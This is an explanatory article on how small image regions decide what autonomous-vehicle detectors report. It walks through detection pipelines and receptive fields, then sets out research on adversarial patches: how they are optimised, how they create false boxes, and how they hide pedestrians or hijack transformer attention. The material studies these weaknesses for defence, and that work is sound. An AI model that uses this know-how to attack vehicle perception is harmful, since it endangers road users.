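# How a small part of the image can decide what an autonomous vehicle detects

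## How a camera image becomes a detection and a driving decision

Autonomous vehicles and driver-assistance systems use cameras to find other road users, lane markings, signs and traffic lights. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, turns each camera image (a frame) into a list of objects or, in some newer systems, directly into a driving decision. A very small part of the frame often determines the result, and usually it should. For example, a distant red light fills far less than a thousandth of the image, but the car should stop for it. However, the same network can give a confident wrong answer because of a sticker on a sign, a stretch of background or one misread digit. Following a single frame through the system shows where a small region gets its influence.

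### From pixels to boxes

A camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels might contain one red traffic light, 20 pixels wide and 40 high. A convolutional network receives the frame as a grid of about 2.07 million pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. It slides small filters, often 3 by 3 cells, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Successive layers repeat this process to produce a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each cell describes one part of the image.

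Along the way the network shrinks the grid, usually by pooling, which merges neighbouring cells into one. *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018) explains that pooling saves computation and widens the receptive field (the set of input pixels that can affect one cell), but loses the resolution needed for small objects. If the network shrinks each side by a factor of 32, one cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, and the whole traffic light covers about four fifths of a cell.

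The detector then proposes candidate boxes. *A Study on Real-Time Object Detection Using Deep Learning* (Bose, Bhumireddy and N, 2026) surveys the main designs. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. It first lays "anchor" boxes of several preset sizes and shapes over every position of the feature map, scores each for whether it holds any object, and adjusts its edges. It then cuts the matching piece out of the feature map, resamples it to a fixed size and classifies it. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") works in one pass. It divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre predicts both the box and the class. Both designs compute a candidate's scores from the features at its own location, so a box can appear there without any separate check against the rest of the scene.

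For each candidate the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Suppose the traffic light gets a logit of 4 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for black (a light that is off). The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives red a probability of 0.83 and green 0.11. If some detail in the image raises only the green logit, from 2 to 5, the probability of green rises to 0.72 and that of red drops to 0.26, although the red logit is still 4.

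Softmax also compares only the classes on its list. A crop of a shop window still gets four values that sum to one, and a high value may mean only that the other three classes fit even worse. Designers can reduce this problem by adding outputs. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier with 313 sign classes, one class for any other sign, and a separate score for whether the crop shows a sign or background.

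The system then applies a confidence threshold and drops or sets aside results that fall below it. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes how version 2.0 of Baidu's open-source driving software does this for traffic lights. The software accepts the most probable colour only if its probability is high enough. Otherwise it reports "black", which here means the status is uncertain. A threshold of 0.7 would accept both the correct red at 0.83 and the wrong green at 0.72.

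A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for one object. To judge whether two boxes cover the same thing, the software computes their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If a box 20 pixels wide and 40 pixels tall moves five pixels sideways, its old and new positions share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes any other whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit. Software that compares boxes across classes will therefore keep a wrong box with a confidence of 0.9 and delete a correct one at 0.8 if they overlap enough. Bose and colleagues note that YOLOv10 does not need this step.

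The system then links results over time. Apollo's last stage, the "Reviser", replaces an uncertain light status with the most recent certain one, and it changes any yellow that follows a red back to red, since signals do not run in that order. But it leaves a definite red or green unchanged, so it does not correct a red light that was confidently classified as green, or a green one classified as red.

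Finally, the result reaches the planner, the module that sets the car's path and speed. In the pipeline described in PIX Moving's *Traffic Light Detection*, the light's colour goes to a "behavior velocity planner", which changes the speed along the planned trajectory. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, describes two errors that matter here in its entry on a set of traffic-light images: a car may fail to notice a light, or it may stop for a red light that does not exist.

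### A label, a box or a verdict on the whole scene

A small region can decide three different sorts of output, and the difference affects what counts as small.

The simplest output is a label for a crop, a piece cut out of the image. Autoware, another open-source driving system, uses several programs to produce one. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_map_based_detector* calculates from a detailed map where in the image a light should appear, and *autoware_traffic_light_fine_detector* finds the exact box inside that area. The crop then goes to a classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole image or crop. According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_classifier*, one such network takes crops of 128 by 128 pixels and reached 99.76% accuracy on Japanese vehicle signals. That figure covers only the last step, after the light has been found. Zhu, Liang and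 colleagues (2016), in *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild*, made the same objection to a well-known German benchmark on which classifiers scored above 99%. The sign fills most of each image in that benchmark, and there are no images without a sign that might confuse the network.

Cropping also makes a small mark a much larger share of the input that the deciding network receives. A mark of 6 by 6 pixels on the traffic light covers 0.0017% of the full frame but 4.5% of a crop that fits the light tightly.

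A detector outputs boxes for a whole scene, each with a class and a confidence score, so it can both miss objects and report objects that aren't there.

The broadest output is a judgement about the whole scene. In *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a network takes one image and chooses among four actions, such as moving forward or stopping, and among 21 explanations. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) reproduces the label table, which lists "Traffic light is green" under "Move forward". Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text. *Impromptu VLA* (2025) provides data for training such models to drive. One question in the data is about the state of any traffic light that affects the car, and the only permitted answers are "Red", "Green", "Yellow" and "None".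 Another is about the plan for the next three seconds, with "STOP" among the permitted speeds. Neither answer comes with a box, so an engineer who gets a wrong "Green" cannot tell from the output which part of the image produced it.

This last form is becoming more common. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that large models trained from camera input to driving behaviour are replacing the chain of separate modules as the industry's main strategy. End-to-end systems can still have internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term for systems whose learned parts train together around the final driving behaviour, and such a system may detect objects as an intermediate step.

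### How researchers score a detector

The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a hand-labelled box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Recalculating both as boxes are added, from most to least confident, gives a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP.

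Suppose a test set contains two red lights, and the detector returns three boxes labelled "red": one on a real light at confidence 0.9, one on a car's tail light at 0.7 and one on the other real light at 0.6. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After the third, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. The average precision for red is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. If the same detector finds one of two green lights and raises no false alarms, the average precision for green is 0.5, and the mAP over both classes is 0.67.

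That number combines false reds, which might make the car brake unnecessarily, with missed greens, which might only make it wait. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that average precision is useful for comparing algorithms but gives limited information about how well any one configuration performs in absolute terms. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* similarly argues that detection metrics may be only weakly relevant to planning. A rare confusion of red with green hardly changes an average over thousands of boxes, even if it matters a lot at the junction where it happens.

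### How little of the frame a light or sign fills

The traffic light in the example measures 20 by 40 pixels, so it covers 800 of the frame's 2,073,600 pixels, or 0.039%. Many systems shrink the frame before the network receives it. NVIDIA's *Light Classification Sample*, for example, reduces 2.3-megapixel video to 960 by 604, about a quarter of the pixels. Shrinking the example frame to 640 by 360 cuts each side to a third and leaves the light with about 89 pixels, roughly 7 by 13. The light still covers 0.039% of the frame, but the network has only a ninth as many pixels from which to determine its colour.

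Real lights are often smaller than this. In Bosch's published dataset of 13,427 frames, each 1280 by 720 pixels, the median traffic light is about 8.5 pixels wide. Dataset Ninja lists the median light area as 159 pixels in the training images and 212 in the test images, or 0.017% and 0.023% of the frame. In *Small, but important*, Sanitz, Wilms and Frintrop (2023) sorted the lights in three driving datasets, including Bosch's, into four size groups, each with between 20% and 30% of the total. Only lights in the largest group cover more than 0.05% of the image, so at least 70% of the lights cover that much or less.

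Signs are usually only slightly larger. Zhu and colleagues describe a typical sign as 80 by 80 pixels in a 2000 by 2000 image, or 0.16% of the image. Researchers had developed most detectors on general-purpose image collections, where the object of interest filled about 20% of the image on average. In the test set of the sign dataset that Zhu's team built, 92% of the signs cover less than 0.2% of the image, according to *Extended Feature Pyramid Network for Small Object Detection* (2020).

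Detectors do worse on small objects. On the Bosch images, the system that Sanitz and colleagues designed for small lights scored an mAP of 0.679 in the largest size group and 0.061 in the smallest. Part of that gap may come from the measure, because the same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a small object. If a predicted box is the right size but sits 5 pixels to the side of a 20 by 40 pixel light and 10 pixels too low, the IoU is 0.39 and the box counts as wrong. With the same shift, an object ten times as wide and high still has an IoU of 0.91.

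Much of the rest comes from lost resolution. When Ertler and colleagues lowered the limit on the longer side of their test images from 4,000 to 2,048 pixels, average precision for small signs (under 32 by 32 pixels) fell from 73.0 to 52.3, while for large signs it rose slightly. A detector designed for small signs can recover much of the loss. Zhu's team compared Fast R-CNN, a general detector, with a network they built for small signs. Fast R-CNN found 24% of the small signs and 86% of the large ones, while the specialised network found 87% and 88%.

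A network that detects the light in 0.039% of the frame and gives it more weight than the remaining 99.96% is working correctly, so relying on a small area of the image is not in itself a fault.

### Three errors behind one confident answer

A detector can fail by relying on the wrong region of the image, or by producing the wrong output from the right region. The output looks the same in every case (a class, perhaps a box, and a high score), so the confidence threshold cannot separate them.

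A network sometimes bases its decision on pixels unrelated to the object. For example, it might label a crop "stop sign" because of a strip of sky along the edge, if similar sky often appeared with stop signs in training. Researchers call it overinterpretation when a network makes a confident decision based on pixels in which people see no meaningful evidence for the class.

An attacker can also plant a pattern deliberately. The attacker chooses the pixels of a confined region, called a patch, to change the network's output, then prints the patch as a sticker or poster. The patch doesn't have to look like the object that the network then reports.

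The third error is misreading the right object. Zhu and colleagues point out that signs within a category have a similar general shape and appearance and differ only in details. Signs for speed limits of 40 and 80 have the same red ring and the same zero, and differ only in the first digit. If that digit measures 20 by 30 pixels in a frame of 2048 by 2048, the correct answer depends on 0.014% of the image. Glare or dirt on the digit can make the network classify one limit as the other, even when it relies on the correct region.

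Some errors are hard to classify. Bosch warns that large round tail lights, which do resemble signal lamps, can be mistaken for traffic lights. A sticker on the digit of a speed sign is both a planted pattern and the cause of a misreading. Covering parts of the image helps to distinguish the errors. If the detection remains when the sign is hidden, unrelated pixels were enough to produce it. If the correct class returns when the sticker is removed, the sticker caused the error. However, covering a misread digit removes the only evidence that could have given the right answer, so that error calls for higher resolution or better training, and reducing the region's influence would make it worse.

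## How a few pixels outweigh the rest in a convolutional network

Errors caused by planted patches are the easiest of these to study, because the researcher knows which pixels caused the wrong output. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses such patches to identify two reasons why a small region can override the rest of an image in ordinary convolutional classifiers. A small patch lies inside the receptive field of most cells in the final feature map, so it can change many of them. It can also create very large scores in those cells, which dominate when the network averages over all cells.

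### How much of the image one cell depends on

After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, each cell depends on 3 by 3 pixels. After a second such layer it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and after a third on 7 by 7. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the width r of the receptive field:

r = 1 + (k(1) − 1) + (k(2) − 1) × s(1) + (k(3) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) + …

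Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of cells the filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters with a stride of 1 give a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2, each step in the later layers spans two pixels, and the receptive field becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels wide.

Because strides multiply, the receptive field soon becomes larger than the image. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, has an overall stride of 32, so it reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. Even the top-left cell's field covers the whole image, starting 239 pixels to the left of it and ending 20 pixels beyond its right edge, with zeros filling the area outside the image. A patch anywhere in the image therefore lies in the receptive field of all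 49 cells.

Among the networks that Araujo and colleagues compared, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field's width, which gives designers a reason to build such wide fields. The widths range from 195 to 3,039 pixels. The researchers suspect that a large field is necessary, but not sufficient, for recognising objects.

ResNet-50's receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels covers 11% of a 1920 by 1080 driving frame, so a patch can affect only the cells around it. But a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, the input size of Autoware's traffic-light classifier, would fit inside the receptive field of every cell, so a patch anywhere in the crop could affect all of them.

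### A patch covering 3% of the image

Xiang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes; ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet; and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small images. They used 5,000 random validation images from ImageNet and the whole validation sets of the other two. The patch covered 3% of the pixels, or a square of about 39 by 39 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

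An algorithm chose the patch's pixels. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × z

where x is the original image, z holds the patch's pixels, and m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm calculates how a change in each patch pixel would affect the classification error, moves every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. An older type of attack changes every pixel of the image by an amount too small to notice. A patch changes only a few pixels, but it can give them any valid colour. For each image the researchers tried five random positions, with 500 steps at each, and kept the most damaging result.

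The network's final layer can be used to find which class each cell favours. ResNet-50 averages the features of all its cells and passes the average through this linear layer to get the logits. Since both steps are linear, their order doesn't matter. Applying the final layer to each cell separately gives that cell's "local logits", and their average across all cells equals the network's ordinary logits. The class with the highest local logit is the cell's local prediction.

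| ResNet-50, from Xiang and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean images | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Added by the patch (percentage points) | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

The patch covered 3% of the image but changed a far larger share of the cells. But the number of wrong cells can't fully explain the result. ResNet-50 classifies most clean ImageNet images correctly even though most local predictions on them are wrong. On ImageNette, 43.6% of local predictions were still right with the patch in place, yet the network misclassified nearly every image.

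The final error rates are for a strong attacker, who had full access to the network and needed only one of the five positions to work. Some of those positions may also have covered part of the object. The images were digital, and none of the three collections is a driving dataset.

### Why two cells out of 49 can decide the average

Suppose a classifier has 49 cells and must choose between the true class and one false class. In 47 cells the true class has a local logit of 2 and the false class has 0. The patch controls the other two cells, where the true class has 0 and the false class has 60. The averages are:

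True class: (47 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 49 = 1.92

False class: (47 × 0 + 2 × 60) / 49 = 2.45

The false class wins with 4% of the cells, and softmax gives it a probability of 0.63.

If the patch controls k cells instead of two, the false class needs a score above 2 × (49 − k) / k in those cells. This threshold is 47 for two cells and 2.9 for 20 cells, which is roughly the share of local predictions that the patch changed on ImageNette. The two causes therefore reinforce each other, because a patch that affects more cells can succeed with less extreme scores.

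The example also depends on logits having no upper limit. If the network converted each cell's logits into probabilities before averaging, no cell could contribute more than 1, and the true class would win by 0.84 to 0.16.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the large local logits of attacked images. The patches tended to produce extremely high values for the false class. A network seems to rely much less on such values to classify clean images correctly. When they capped the local logits of an undefended ResNet-50 at 15 and set negative ones to zero, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell only from 97.0% to 96.7%.

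The same cap did more damage to BagNet-17, a related network whose cells each depend on only 17 by 17 pixels, reducing its accuracy from 85.4% to 73.3%. The researchers explain that most small pieces of a tiny image are unrecognisable, so the few informative cells need large logits to outweigh the many wrong ones. Large logits can therefore carry real evidence, which can be lost when a defence caps them or masks suspiciously high scores, as PatchGuard, the defence the paper is named after, does.

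### Influence is strongest at the centre of the field

In these tests the patch lay in the receptive field of every cell, but it did not change every local prediction. Of the local predictions that were right on clean images, it turned a net 61% wrong on ImageNet, 49% on ImageNette and 55% on CIFAR-10. One likely reason, which Xiang and colleagues also give, is that a cell depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges.

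In a convolutional network, an output cell depends on a region of pixels, and those at the centre of the region can affect it by more routes than those at the edge. With a single row of pixels and filters three cells wide, an output cell after two layers depends on five pixels. The middle pixel can affect it by three routes, its neighbours by two each, and the outermost pixels by one each. After three layers, the numbers of routes are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical numbers multiply, so after three layers the central pixel has 49 routes to the output cell, compared with one for a corner pixel.

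Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the term effective receptive field for the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence on a cell. They measure influence by the derivative, which is how much the cell's value changes when a pixel changes slightly. For a simplified network, with no nonlinear steps and the same filter weights in every layer, they proved that influence approaches a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve as layers are added. If all weights in a filter are equal, the standard deviation of that curve is

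√(n × (k² − 1) / 12)

for n layers of filters with width k. Ten layers of width 3 give a full receptive field 21 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 2.6 pixels. Forty layers give 81 pixels and 5.2. Making the network four times as deep makes the full field almost four times as wide, but the effective field only doubles.

The formula is only a guide to real networks, which have nonlinear steps and different weights in each layer. Luo and colleagues also measured a network they trained to label every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its full receptive field was 505 by 505 pixels, while its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 after. Each cell of the network's output corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, so after training an altered pixel was in the full field of about 1,000 cells but the effective field of only about 70.

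*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports a similar result for ResNet-101, measured on 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1024 by 1024. The full field of the central cell covers the entire image, but half of the total contribution came from a central area that makes up 3.2% of it. The real concentration is probably stronger, because the calculation takes the logarithm of the contributions, which evens them out. The size of this area depends on the network's design, and was 43.2% of the image in RepLKNet-31, which has filters up to 31 cells wide.

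A patch could affect any cell whose receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels includes it, but it is likely to have much influence only on cells whose effective field includes it. A patch close to the object should therefore usually do more harm than one in a far corner.

A distant patch can still matter. The derivative describes the effect of small changes to ordinary images, whereas a patch makes large changes in a pattern that an algorithm has chosen to alter the output. Pixels that each have little influence may together be enough to change the detection if they all shift the output in the same direction.

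### Creating a false box and hiding a real object

Detectors score locations separately, so a patch does not have to win an average over the whole image. If YOLO's grid has S by S cells and each predicts B boxes, there are B × S² candidates. A grid of 13 by 13 with five boxes per cell, for instance, gives 845. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, give the score of each candidate as a product:

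score = P(object) × P(class, given an object)

One of these candidates is enough to produce a false box. Suppose a patch on an empty wall raises P(object) for one candidate to 0.9 and the probability of "stop sign" to 0.8. The score is 0.72, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports a stop sign. The low scores of the other 844 candidates don't reduce it. Non-maximum suppression removes the false box only if a more confident box overlaps it. The patch also has the most influence on the cell that predicts the false box, because it sits at the centre of that cell's receptive field.

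Hiding an object is harder. Suppose three overlapping candidates for a pedestrian have scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps only the first. If a patch lowers only that score to 0.3, the detector keeps the second candidate instead and reports the pedestrian at 0.85. The patch must lower all three scores below the threshold. It can do this by reducing either P(object) or the class probability, since the score is their product. A candidate with P(object) at 0.95 still scores below the threshold if the probability of "pedestrian" falls to 0.3.

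According to *DPatch* (2018), a patch that fooled classifiers failed against the detector Faster R-CNN, which classifies about 20,000 regions per image, far more than such a patch can affect. The researchers then trained a new patch against the detector. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels was enough to stop the detector from locating real objects, or to make it detect only the patch.

A patch can even hide an object that it doesn't touch. Saha and colleagues put a patch of 100 by 100 pixels near the top-left corner of 416 by 416 images, covering just under 6% of the area. They used only images in which no object of the target class overlapped the patch. With a patch made separately for each image, the mAP of YOLOv2 fell from 76.04 to 55.42. They ignored false boxes at the patch in these scores, so the drop comes from real objects that the detector missed or scored too low. Plain white patches and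 random noise did not reduce accuracy, so the chosen pattern caused the loss. A single patch per class, trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, did almost as much damage.

These results show that the outer part of the receptive field has enough influence to matter, but YOLOv2 kept most of its accuracy, which is consistent with that influence being weak. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) reports a similar limit in a physical test, using a patch printed on ordinary paper and held in front of a webcam running YOLOv3. The patch had less effect on objects farther away. When it was off to the side, it had to be larger to suppress distant detections, and it failed against detections with high enough confidence.

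Shrinking the receptive field is a difficult solution because it can make a detector perform poorly on clean images. Saha's team found this when they replaced the later filters of YOLOv2 with 1 by 1 filters, which do not enlarge the field.

### Results on detectors from 2025 and 2026

The case study of local logits is from 2020 and covers only classifiers. Recent work on detectors mostly measures how much damage patches do, and has not established how much of the damage comes from each cause.

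The largest of these comparisons is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025). They generated 94 patches with 13 attack methods and applied them to photographs of people, which gave 94,000 images. In the main test, they used hiding attacks on 11 detectors, with patches they had optimised using full access to the detectors. Without any defence, the detectors' average precision for people had a mean of 30.74 out of 100. It ranged from 4.56 for DDETR, which combines image regions through attention, to 65.14 for YOLOv7. Two-stage designs were not consistently safer than one-pass designs. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, scored 46.37, about the same as the one-pass YOLOv5 at 46.03, but the closely related two-stage Mask R-CNN scored 28.89.

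The people in these images remained detectable. YOLOv3 scored 28.4 on patched images without a defence and 88.50 when a separate program first located and removed the patches. Most of the loss therefore came from the patch itself, not from difficult photographs or the part of each person it covered.

The pattern on the patch affected average precision more than the number of patches did. Average precision was between 34 and 44 under three attacks that produce conspicuous patterns, but above 70 under two that produce natural-looking ones. One attack lowered YOLOv3's average precision to 32.20 with a single patch and to 27.14 with three.

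Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 of the patches with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% with distance, so the patches lost much of their effect as they became smaller in the image. This matters for driving because a car often has to detect a person from much farther away. The tests also favoured the attacker, since a hiding patch sits on the person, close to the centre of the receptive fields that matter most. The benchmark stops at YOLOv7 and tests people, not signs or traffic lights.

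*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the scores a detector returns, without access to the network's weights. In one example, a digital patch 60 pixels wide changes YOLO's top result from "boat" at 0.91 to "cat" at 0.92. In another, a printed patch changes "bicycle" at 0.95 to "motorbike" at 0.36. These single demonstrations don't show how often the attack works, but the two errors would affect a car differently. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report the cat but drop the motorbike. Since "motorbike" was the top result, the bicycle would then be missing from the output.

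## How attention lets one small patch affect every detection

In a convolutional network, a patch mostly affects nearby cells. Transformers, which are built around an operation called attention, can pass information between any two regions of an image in a single layer. This helps a detector use the whole scene to recognise an object, but under some conditions it also lets one small region supply most of the information that reaches every other region.

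### Queries, keys and values

A transformer works on tokens, vectors that each represent one region of the image. The Vision Transformer (ViT), a classifier, splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and makes a token from each. The Detection Transformer (DETR) first runs a convolutional network and uses each cell of the resulting feature map as a token.

An attention layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the layer then takes four steps:

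1. It computes the dot product of the token's query with every token's key, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is a score, which is high when the two vectors point in a similar direction.
2. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This stops scores from growing just because the vectors are longer.
3. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives one attention weight per token.
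4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer usually runs several of these calculations in parallel and adds the result to each token. In DETR, a stack of these layers, called the encoder, updates the image tokens. A second stack, the decoder, reads the updated tokens using a set of learned "object queries", each of which can produce one detection. Every detection therefore depends on the encoder's tokens.

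### One key out of 400

Suppose an image has 400 tokens, so that each stands for 0.25% of the area. For one query, a single key has a score 8 higher than all the others, which are equal. Its attention weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 399) = 2,981 / 3,380 = 0.88

The other 399 tokens share the remaining 12% of the attention weight. A convolutional classifier that averages local logits gives each cell a fixed share of the average, but in attention the shares depend on the image, so a patch can increase its own share.

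The weight rises steeply with the gap in scores. A gap of 4 gives the key 12% of the attention and a gap of 6 gives it 50%. Using more tokens offers little protection. With 2,500 tokens, a gap of 8 still gives 54%, and a gap of 9.8 brings the weight back to 88%.

But this is the result for only one query. Softmax runs separately for each query, so a patch can affect the whole scene in this way only if its key has a high score for nearly every query.

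### When one key scores highest for every query

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) used simulated tokens to find the smallest change to one token that made at least 95% of queries give its key an attention weight of 0.99 or more. A smaller change was enough when the matrices that produce queries and keys had larger weights, when the vectors had more entries, or when the average input was further from zero.

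For example, suppose every query has 64 entries, all close to 2. Raising each entry of one key by 0.5 adds about 64 × 2 × 0.5 = 64 to its dot product with every query. Dividing by √64 leaves the score about 8 higher, the same gap as in the 400-token example. With 16 entries per vector, the same change would raise the score by only about 4. Larger matrix weights help the attacker because they enlarge both the queries and any change in the key.

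The change raises the key's score for every query because the queries are alike. If half of them had entries close to −2, the change would lower the key's score for that half by 8. Inputs with an average far from zero push the queries into one cluster and the keys into another, so moving a single key towards the cluster of queries raises its score for all of them.

Trained transformers appear to meet these conditions. Their vectors are long, and their normalisation layers usually leave the inputs off-centre. To judge the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues multiplied the query and key matrices and calculated the product's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. In the first layer of the base-size ViT, this value was 0.80 with random weights and 61.0 after training. In DeiT, which has the same design but a different training procedure, it reached 175.3.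 In the fifth encoder layer of DETR, it rose from 1.28 to 49.8.

### Results on classifiers and on DETR

These figures only suggest a weakness, so the researchers attacked the trained networks directly, with full access to their internal values. They placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top-left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it exactly filled one of the transformer's squares. The patch covered 0.5% of images 224 pixels wide and 0.17% of images 384 pixels wide. One version of the attack targeted only the final classification, while another also targeted the attention scores.

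| Accuracy, from Lovisotto and colleagues | No patch | Ordinary attack | Attack that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT tiny, 224 pixels | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT base, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT base, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT tiny, 224 pixels | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT base, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
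| DeiT base, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Accuracy fell to exactly 0% only for the two smallest models, and the ordinary attack alone was enough for one of them. The largest DeiT kept about half of its accuracy. Patch size also mattered a lot. With a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 0.13% of the image, the base-size ViT still classified 50.1% of images correctly and the base-size DeiT 65.3%.

For DETR, the team used 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The patch was again near the top-left corner and was meant to make the detector miss objects elsewhere. The scores exclude any box that lies mostly within the patch. The table gives the results for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. Two of the four versions of DETR use a feature map with twice the resolution.

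| mAP of DETR, from Lovisotto and colleagues | No patch | Ordinary attack | Attack that also targets attention | Same attack, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| ResNet-50, finer map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| ResNet-101, finer map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

The paper's abstract highlights an mAP below 3, but only one of the four versions fell that low. The last column is better evidence of how the attack works. DETR starts with a convolutional network, so a patch changes many tokens. The researchers replaced only the token whose key the attack had targeted with its value from the clean image. This restored most or nearly all of the lost accuracy, although the image had at least 625 tokens. With the same replacement under the ordinary attack, the ResNet-101 version scored only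 33.35. Unlike the ordinary attack, then, the attack on attention did its damage almost entirely through one token.

### Why earlier attacks understated the weakness

Attack algorithms usually follow the gradient (the effect of a slight change in each pixel), but softmax makes the gradient a poor guide to increasing a key's attention. An attention weight w rises with its own score at a rate of w × (1 − w). If all 400 keys start with equal scores, w is 0.0025 and the rate is also about 0.0025. Once a key has half the attention, the rate is 0.25, 100 times higher. The gradient at the start therefore gives an algorithm little indication of how much attention the key could gain from a higher score.

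Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Ordinary attacks therefore mainly changed the content of the patch's token and did little to change how much of that content reached the other tokens. Their new attack avoided this problem by using the attention scores before softmax.

A later experiment supports the explanation. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR's attention with faint changes to the whole image. mAP fell from 42.1 to 0.97 when they targeted the scores before softmax, but only to 7.96 when they targeted the weights after softmax with the same aim.

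However, part of the earlier underestimate came from weak search algorithms. On the base-size ViT, the simplest ordinary attack left accuracy at 13.5%. A better search method that also didn't target attention reduced this to 3.1%, and targeting attention removed only the last three points.

### Are transformers easier to fool than convolutional networks?

Early studies concluded that transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. *Patch-Fool* (2022) summarises this work, including a finding that ViTs trained on enough data were at least as robust as comparable ResNets to natural corruption and adversarial changes. The usual explanation was that transformers use relationships across the whole image, while convolutional networks rely on local detail that is easier to disturb. But several of these studies altered the entire image, as *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision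 Transformers* (2023) points out, so they do not show what a patch can do.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested both kinds of damage on ResNet-50 and the small DeiT, two networks of similar size that they trained the same way. They used only images that both networks classified correctly when clean. With natural corruption, such as blur or noise, in 96 of the 196 squares, ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2% of images and DeiT 7.4%. With a single adversarial patch, ResNet-50 did better, misclassifying 30.6% of images compared with DeiT's 61.5%. Two patches, covering 1% of the image, raised these rates to 59.3% and 95.4%.

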